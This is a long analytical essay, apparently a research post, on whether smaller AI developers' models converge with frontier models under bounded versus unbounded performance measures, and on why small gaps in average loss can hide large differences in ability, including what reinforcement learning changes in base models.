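Pretraining loss also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a base model learns to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. Gundlach and colleagues say they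 are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, because it changes what models learn and not just how well they learn it.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

Even consistently shrinking differences in benchmark scores wouldn't settle whether models are converging, because scores can't go above 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on this limit. The first paper's three authors also worked on this one.

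Suppose P(C) is a model's performance at effective compute C, and P never falls as C grows. One developer's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the other's by a larger factor b. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if, for every such a and b above 1 and every starting point C₀,

P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as t grows

A performance measure is "mighty" if the difference between the two developers doesn't vanish, and "meek" if it does. Every bounded measure is meek, because performance that keeps rising but can't pass a ceiling must approach a limit. Both developers approach the same limit, although the leader gets close to it sooner.

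An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. To see why this is the dividing line, take P = log log C. The logarithm of b^t · C₀ is t · ln b + ln C₀, and for large t the ratio of the two developers' logarithms approaches ln b / ln a. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a constant difference:

ln(ln b / ln a) = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) = 0.66

The leader's advantage therefore settles at 0.66 rather than zero. The advantage increases every year on a measure that grows like log C. The theorem also requires that growth relative to log log C eventually stops fluctuating.

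This condition is very demanding. At 10^26 operations, log log C is about 4.1, and raising it by 1 would take about 10^71 operations. An unbounded measure that grows even more slowly than log log C hardly improves at all, so in practice convergence requires a bounded measure.

#### Error rates and orders of magnitude

The same results can often be stated on either kind of scale. Suppose a question has only one correct answer, which is T tokens long, and the model gives each correct token a probability of e^(−L), where L is its reducible loss. If errors are independent, the model answers correctly with probability e^(−LT), so its error rate is about LT when LT is small. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but Fogelson and colleagues also consider the base-10 logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate, which grows in proportion to log C and has no upper limit. Engineers call this the number of nines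 of reliability. An accuracy of 90% has one nine, 99% has two, and 99.9% has three.

For a ten-token answer, this formula gives model A an accuracy of 37% and model B 24%. With a million times as much compute each, they would reach 89% and 85%, and with a million times more again, 98.6% and 98.0%. The difference in accuracy almost disappears, but B still makes about 1.4 times as many errors as A and needs ten times as much compute to match A's accuracy.

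These percentages are only illustrations, because reducible loss on ordinary text includes many tokens that have nothing to do with whether an answer is right. But the choice of scale also matters for real systems. Someone who checks a model's every answer may not care whether it is right 98.0% or 98.6% of the time, but someone who runs it unsupervised a million times will get about 6,000 more errors at the lower rate.

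#### Success rate and task length

Suppose a task has n steps and the model independently gets each one wrong with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. At an error rate of 1% per step, it completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to about 95%, and all further halvings together can add at most another five points. But the longest task the model completes at least half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 138 with the first halving, and it roughly doubles again with each further one.

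METR's time horizon measures task length in this way, using the time a task takes people. Fogelson and colleagues model a leader whose horizon doubles every seven months and a small developer who follows the same path 0.55 times as fast, with both starting at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. Their constants give these figures:

| Start of year | One-hour tasks completed, leader | One-hour tasks completed, small developer | 50% horizon, leader | 50% horizon, small developer |
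|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 87% | 53% | 9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 2030 | 99% | 86% | 320 hours | 8 hours |
| 2035 | over 99.9% | 99% | 121,000 hours | 220 hours |

For customers, the two would converge on one-hour tasks, but the leader would pull further ahead on whole projects. Fogelson and colleagues stress that these are stylized estimates, not forecasts. The doubling time is also out of date. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports a doubling about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, which would speed up both trends.

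Programs have already converged on the bounded measure in some games. In games such as Hex, a player's strength grows as a power of training compute, where strength is defined so that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' strengths. Chess programs may keep getting stronger for a long time, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. The differences between programs still matter to someone entering a tournament against other programs.

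### Loss gaps and token counts

The number of tokens an ideal judge needs to tell a model from human text is also an unbounded measure, if the entropy floor is right. At a 10% error rate, that number is 1.758 divided by the reducible loss, which on the running curve gives

tokens = 0.00164 · C^0.155

A power of C grows much faster than log log C, so this measure is strong. It uses the same losses as the loss gap but leads to the opposite conclusion as both models improve. The table multiplies the compute of A and B by a million.

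| | Original compute | A million times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gap, nats per token | 0.043 | 0.005 |
| Tokens to tell A from human text | 17.6 | 150 |
| Tokens to tell B from human text | 12.3 | 105 |
| A's tokens divided by B's | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| A's tokens minus B's | 5 | 45 |

Both reducible losses in the table fall to 12% of their original values, so A's lead also shrinks to 12% when measured by the loss gap. Both token counts grow 8.5-fold, so A's lead grows 8.5-fold when measured by the difference between them and stays constant when measured by their ratio.

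Gundlach and colleagues use as evidence for convergence the number of tokens needed to tell which of two models predicts text better. Their formula gives 62 tokens for the original pair and about 530 for the improved pair. The improved models are therefore harder to rank by prediction, even though A's lead in passing for human has grown.

With a slowdown factor of 53, the improved A could pass as human over about 7,900 tokens and the improved B over about 5,600, the length of an average scientific paper. For writing one such paper, B has just caught up and A's extra compute is of little use. But if longer texts are more valuable, A's lead has some value, and it has grown from 280 tokens to 2,400.

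A's compute stays ten times B's in this example. In the scenario with the $1,000 developer, the leader's relative lead in tokens also grows, by 22% a year. When the loss gap peaks after 3.3 years, the leader's token count is 1.9 times the small developer's. After ten years, the loss gap is less than half its peak, but the leader's count is 124 and the small developer's is 17, a ratio of 7.2.

These conclusions depend on the entropy floor. If it is 1.65 instead of 1.70, models on this curve always stay at least 0.05 nats per token above it, so their token counts can't exceed 35. This ceiling makes the token count meek. With the original compute, the counts for A and B would be 11.7 and 9.1, and with a million times as much, they would be 28.5 and 26.3, so the difference would shrink from 2.6 tokens to 2.1. An error this small in the floor can therefore change whether the models converge on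 this measure, and that error can't be detected from the loss gap.

### Whether progress is shared

For bounded measures, the leader's advantage disappears because better hardware and algorithms keep increasing what a fixed budget can buy. Recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than the 2.8-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues assume. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the loss gap would peak after 2.4 years instead of 3.3 if everyone benefits from the progress.

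MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the rate of catch-up progress at 16- to 60-fold per year for 2023 to 2025. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient algorithms with large amounts of compute. Later models could match them with much less compute even if the best algorithms had not improved that much. That makes the estimate a poor measure of progress at the frontier, but it shows that followers can catch up quickly with a leader that uses compute inefficiently.

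Other evidence suggests that models trained with a fixed amount of compute improve much less over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examined thousands of publicly released models and estimated the best performance reliably achievable with a given amount of compute. This limit stayed stable over time for most tasks, though mathematical reasoning was a notable exception. If that holds in general, a small developer's models improve mainly because cheaper hardware lets it buy more compute.

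In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the amount assumed for model A. This supports the claim that better algorithms can substitute for a lot of compute, but it doesn't show that others can use those algorithms.

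Anthropic treats some of this knowledge as a competitive advantage. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If leaders keep their algorithms secret, the small developer's effective compute grows more slowly while the leader's still grows 14-fold a year. The table shows the effect on the loss gap.

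| Algorithmic progress available to the small developer | Peak of the gap | Largest gap, nats per token | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, 2.8-fold a year | 3.3 years | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Half of it on a logarithmic scale, 1.7-fold a year | 4.1 years | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| None, only better hardware | 5.8 years | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could slow convergence substantially, but bounded measures still converge in the long run, they argue, as long as some progress is shared. If only hardware improves, the gap eventually shrinks by about 5% a year, so it would take about another 13 years to halve. We therefore can't infer much from the long-run limit about competition between developers this decade.

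Compute and algorithms are also less separate than the argument assumes, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, ten times as much research compute with the same labor makes progress 2.8 times as fast, so a lead in compute can become a lead in algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also models algorithmic progress as partly the result of investment in compute. If leaders cut their spending, followers would then have fewer new algorithms to copy.

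Even a published algorithm can help the leader more than others. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Fogelson and colleagues treat such techniques as faster growth in the leader's compute. Faster growth makes the leader's temporary advantage larger but doesn't change which measures are meek.

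### Compute advantages and export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to limit what its rivals can do with AI. Fogelson and colleagues argue that, under a bounded measure, such controls delay a rival but don't hold it back permanently. The length of the delay depends on which kinds of progress still reach the rival. Suppose controls limit the rival to model B's compute, and it needs ten times as much effective compute to reach model A's present loss.

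| Progress that reaches the rival | Growth in its effective compute | Time to reach A's present loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms | 3.92-fold a year | 1.7 years |
| Algorithms only | 2.8-fold a year | 2.2 years |
| Hardware only | 1.4-fold a year | 6.8 years |
| Neither | none | never |

On these assumptions, cutting the rival off from better chips adds only about half a year if it still gets the algorithms, while cutting it off from the algorithms adds about five years. Export controls on chips would work much better if leaders also kept their algorithms secret, but secrecy would also slow allies and small developers.

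A delay can still be valuable. Some dangers depend on whether a model can do a particular thing at all, such as guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once small developers' models can do that, the danger remains even if the leader's models are better in other ways. Gundlach and colleagues describe the period before then as a governance window, in which a few organizations can study the most capable models and prepare safeguards. Those organizations can also use that time to accumulate power.

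Under an unbounded measure, an advantage in compute lasts. A rival held to a tenth of the leader's compute stays at 70% of the leader's token count, and the absolute difference grows as both improve. Controls on compute could then preserve a lead in the length of projects models can complete or the number of targets they can attack at once, and a company's heavy spending would protect it from competitors. Even under a bounded measure, the leader benefits from winner-take-all contests. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a tiny remaining difference can decide who gets all the money.

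Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute can also miss powerful models if those models need less. Gundlach and colleagues note that US and EU policies have focused on models above 10^26 and 10^25 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, raises this problem for proposed international agreements that would let developers publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. A commenter points out in reply that Anthropic's statement covers most, but not all, of its 2026 models, and that the largest probably used more compute.

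Gundlach and colleagues suggest regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as well as compute. Tadepalli's model supports restricting the compute that developers use for research, which would slow both the discovery of new algorithms and the training of large models.

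## How a small average gap can hide a large difference in ability

Loss is an average over every token, so a model can gain an ability while its loss hardly changes. Its loss can also fall considerably without the model getting better at anything people want from it.

### From 1% to 100%

Suppose a weak model answers a certain kind of question correctly 1% of the time. A strong model is the same model conditioned on being correct. It gives every wrong answer a probability of zero and every correct answer 100 times the probability that the weak model gives it, so its probabilities still add up to 1. On a correct answer written by a human, the strong model's loss is lower by

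ln 100 = 4.6 nats

whichever correct answer the human chose. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0046 nats per token. If such answers make up one text in a thousand, all texts are equally long, and the models agree on the rest, the average loss gap is 0.0000046 nats per token. This is about 1/9,300 of the gap between A and B. On the running curve, 0.03% more compute would lower A's loss by the same amount.

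Even if the question were so hard that the weak model got it right only once in a million attempts, the difference would be ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats per answer, only three times as much.

Bayes' rule shows which tokens the 4.6 nats come from. Let s be the weak model's chance of reaching a correct answer from a given point in the text. The strong model's probability for the next token is then

strong(w) = weak(w) · (s after w) / (s before w)

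so the log-ratio at each token is the change in ln s. These changes add up to ln 1 − ln 0.01 = 4.6. If the weak model fails only because it usually starts with a bad plan, the whole difference lies in the few tokens that choose the plan.

Human mistakes can shrink the gap further. A model that never makes a mistake has an infinite loss if the corpus contains even one. Suppose instead that the strong model is right 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over wrong answers in the same proportions as the weak model. Its loss is then 4.6 nats lower than the weak model's on each correct human answer and 4.6 nats higher on each wrong one. If half of the human answers are wrong, the two models have the same loss, and if most are wrong, the strong model has the higher loss.

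In *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), Theis, van den Oord and Bethge apply the same arithmetic to images, crediting it to an earlier paper by van den Oord and Dambre. They mix a good image model with white noise so that 99% of the samples are noise. The mixture gives every image at least 1% of the probability the good model does, so its loss on a whole image is at most 4.6 nats higher. The losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats, even on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Mixing in stored training images instead of noise would make 99% of the samples look real, and would also raise the loss by at most 4.6 nats. They conclude that likelihood and the appearance of samples are largely independent.

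The weak model is a mixture of this kind, with 1% strong model and 99% wrong answers. But the image mixture still works well on tasks that start from a real image, such as classifying it, because the image shows that the noise model doesn't apply. The weak model is still wrong 99% of the time even after reading the question.

The gap of 43 nats between A and B could also arise without A reasoning any better than B. Suppose that each 1,000 tokens contain 20 names and 22 words with both a British and an American spelling. A gives each name four times the probability that B does. A also always predicts the right spelling, while B gives the two spellings equal probability. The names then account for 27.7 nats and the spellings for 15.3, which together make up the entire gap.

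### The last sliver of loss

Some people think that the most valuable abilities account for the smallest part of the loss. In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, Gwern describes what a model learns as its loss falls. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and knowing how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5. Learning vocabulary and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4 bits, and at about 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, each improvement is smaller and takes more understanding.

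In Gwern's example sentence, Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, although every reader would notice the wrong pronoun. At four bytes per token, the gap between A and B equals about one such guess every 65 characters. Other errors add far less. Gwern estimates that calling a character dead ten sentences after calling them alive adds under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

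Gwern compares small gaps in average loss with differences in human decisions. Most people handle everyday actions about equally well and differ mainly in rare choices, one of which can send a person to prison. A small improvement in average decisions can therefore matter a great deal if it affects those choices.

This argument explains how a small drop in loss could bring a large gain in ability, but it is not a measurement. Gwern also cites the drop in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which was only about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.73 nats. It seemed to be about half because the GPT-2 figure cited, 3.3, was in bits. If anything, the smaller drop strengthens the claim that small drops can matter. Gwern also gives two reasons for doubt: there might not be enough text to teach the subtlest skills, or models might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason.

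One commentator worried that if most of the abilities people associate with human-level AI lie in a tiny range of loss just above the entropy floor, developers might need vastly larger test sets to tell a real improvement from sampling noise.

If the strong and weak models differ only on the one text in a thousand, about 4 million tokens are enough to measure their loss gap with a standard error half the size of the gap. If they also differ elsewhere as much as A and B do with independent errors, the same precision takes about 90 billion tokens. Someone who already knew which questions to ask could tell the models apart by asking each one ten of them.

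### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of why later improvements in loss are so small. It proposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete units, called quanta, and that training acquires the most frequently used ones first.

To see how this produces a scaling law, number the skills from most to least common, and suppose that the share of tokens requiring skill k is proportional to k^−(1+α). Also suppose that lacking a skill costs the same number of nats each time it is needed. A model with the n most common skills then pays for all the others:

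reducible loss ∝ Σ k^−(1+α) over all k > n ≈ n^−α / α

This is a power law, like the fitted ones. If the number of skills is proportional to the number of parameters, α is the 2022 exponent for model size, 0.339. A model that goes from one million skills to ten million gains nine million skills, but the part of its reducible loss that depends on size falls only by a factor of 2.2. Predicting text requires the ten-millionth skill about 1/22 as often as the millionth.

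According to the theory, a model acquires each skill abruptly, but the loss curve is smooth because it averages over millions of skills. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power law on toy datasets. For language models, they automatically sorted predictions into skills using gradients, which show how training on a token would change the parameters. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed the power law that the theory requires, though they call this result tentative.

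The theory predicts the exponent for data less accurately. The rarer a skill, the more text a model must read to learn it, and under these assumptions the loss falls with the number of training tokens as D^(−α/(1+α)). An α of 0.339 gives an exponent of 0.253, fairly close to the 0.285 in the 2022 fit. But the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has a size exponent of 0.348, from which the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.258, while the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to the refit, though the paper doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling either.

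Even if the theory is right, the rarest skills need not be the most valuable. In restating the theory, *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) says that training favors a skill according to its usefulness, but this means usefulness for reducing loss. A model may learn the names of minor celebrities before it learns a proof technique. The last small part of the loss would then come from a huge number of unlearned skills, most of them trivial.

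The order also depends on the training text, so developers can change it. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) filtered a web corpus to bring its word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks. They measured the match by the cross-entropy between the two sets of word frequencies, which involves no language model. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each of five versions of the corpus. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost linearly, by about 14 percentage points for each bit of cross-entropy removed (correlation −0.997). Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. The improvement was therefore specific to the kind of text the filter favored, and an average over a broad corpus could easily miss it.

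### How well average loss predicts ability

Across real models, lower loss often goes with greater ability, though these arguments show that it doesn't have to. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared models' benchmark scores with the average number of bits they need per character of text, and found correlations of −0.881 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, −0.890 for MMLU, and −0.951 for the trivia test TriviaQA. The paper also reports linear relationships for coding and mathematics, and calls the link a universal principle.

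The correlations are high, but they still allow substantial differences in ability. At a correlation of −0.89, the errors in predicting a model's score from its loss have a standard deviation 46% as large as that of the scores. The correlations also cover models with quite different losses, so they are weak evidence about two models whose losses are almost the same.

The link is probably close because more compute improves most kinds of prediction together, so loss on names is a fair guide to loss on arithmetic. If that is right, the link should weaken when training improves some predictions but makes others worse. Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, found this in small models that write children's stories. They trained one model in the ordinary way and used it as a teacher for students of the same size. Each student learned to match the teacher's probabilities, in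 some cases only for the 5, 15 or 40 most probable tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated 200 continuations by each model from 1 to 5.

| | Average loss | Median loss | 95th percentile of loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
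| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student has the highest average loss and the highest rating. Its loss is 0.266 nats per token above the teacher's, about six times the gap between A and B. It predicts typical tokens better than the teacher does but gives too little probability to unusual ones. The judge reads only the student's output, so the rating doesn't reflect the words in human text that the student predicts poorly. The ratings differ very little, but the pattern holds across more models. For 15 saved versions of the teacher and its students, the rank correlation between average loss and rating was only −0.186, compared with −0.911 for median loss. For 18 versions of ordinarily trained models that differed in size, learning rate and training length, average loss tracked rating almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.977.

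Guo and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between loss and failure rate when they taught 120 invented facts to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the data, its average loss on new questions about these facts rose by 60%, but its failure rate rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. The model probably became more confident in all its answers, so its wrong answers added much more to the loss.

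They recommend reporting the median and other percentiles of the loss alongside the average. These are easy to compute, and a large difference between them is a warning that common and rare tokens have changed in different ways. But the median can't replace a test of ability, because it would not show any of the difference between the weak and strong models, which affects at most one token in a thousand.

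### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

Reinforcement learning nearly turns the weak model into the strong one. A base model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that of all models that are always correct, the one closest to the base model in KL divergence is the base model conditioned on being correct. For any model that is always correct, the divergence splits in two:

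KL(model‖base) = KL(model‖conditioned base) + ln(1/s)

where s is the base model's success rate. The first term is zero only for the conditioned model, so perfect accuracy costs at least ln(1/s) nats per answer, or 4.6 if s is 1%. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest always-correct model that the network can represent. In their experiments, it reached a given accuracy with a much smaller divergence than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples written by others.

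If a model improves without becoming perfect, the minimum is the KL divergence between two coin flips whose chances of heads are the new and old success rates. The table applies this to two recent experiments, described below. It also includes a model that the researchers changed only by forcing the opening of each answer.

| Change | Accuracy | Nats per answer | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
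| Weak model to strong model | 1% to 100% | 4.6 | 0.0046 |
| Olmo-3-7B, forced opening | 42% to 78% | about 2 | 0.0003 |
| Olmo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 42% to 75% | at least 0.22 | at least 0.00002 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 10% to 19% | at least 0.04 | at least 0.000006 |

These are divergences on the changed model's own answers, so they aren't loss gaps on human text. The minimums show that the gains in accuracy don't require a large divergence, but they don't measure how far reinforcement learning actually moved the models.

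#### The first two tokens

The forced opening comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), which made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin each answer with a period, a paragraph break and "Okay". This raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model had a 0.14 probability of starting this way, so forcing it produces a KL divergence from the base model of ln(1/0.14), or about 2 nats, spread over an average of 6,700 tokens.

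Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the same opening to 0.65. The KL divergence between the trained model and its base peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small after that. The base model got 77.7% right when it continued openings written by the trained model, but the trained model got only 43.7% right when it continued openings written by the base model.

The base model resembles the mixture that Theis and colleagues describe. It has learned from both bare answers and long worked solutions, and the first tokens largely determine which it imitates.

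| How the base model's answer began | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph break | 29% | 72% |
| Single new line | 56% | 25% |
| Anything else | 15% | 46% |

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic worked solutions in a late stage of Olmo's training data. To test whether this is why the word has its effect, Wang and colleagues repeated part of that stage with "chicken" in place of "okay". Answers that began with "Chicken" were then right 37.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% without the replacement.

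They also edited a single weight matrix to make the base model produce the opening by itself. This recovered much of the gain in accuracy but hardly changed the model's perplexity on web text, so the two versions would have had almost the same average loss.

An opening can't bring out an ability that the base model lacks. With the same prompt, Llama-3.1-8B solved 0.5% of the problems, and none of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried raised this above 2%.

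#### Later decisions

On harder problems, the opening accounts for less of the gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of this gain.

They then let the base model write, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable token, they used the trained model's choice. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, so far fewer tokens may have been decisive. Simple rules couldn't reproduce these substitutions. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that made the base model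 write it at certain points cut accuracy to 4.5%.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found similarly concentrated changes in a model with 32 billion parameters. It measured them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two models' KL divergences from the average of their distributions and so never exceeds ln 2. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of tokens after one kind of reinforcement learning and more than 98% after another. Inserting a small number of the base model's token choices into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

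Conditioning a model on success can only make it more likely to give answers it could already have given. Zhang and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once and the trained model solved 61.4%. Even the weak model, which is right 1% of the time, would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. But the base model with substituted tokens solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model. Some of the trained model's choices are therefore more useful than you would expect from its own results over many attempts.
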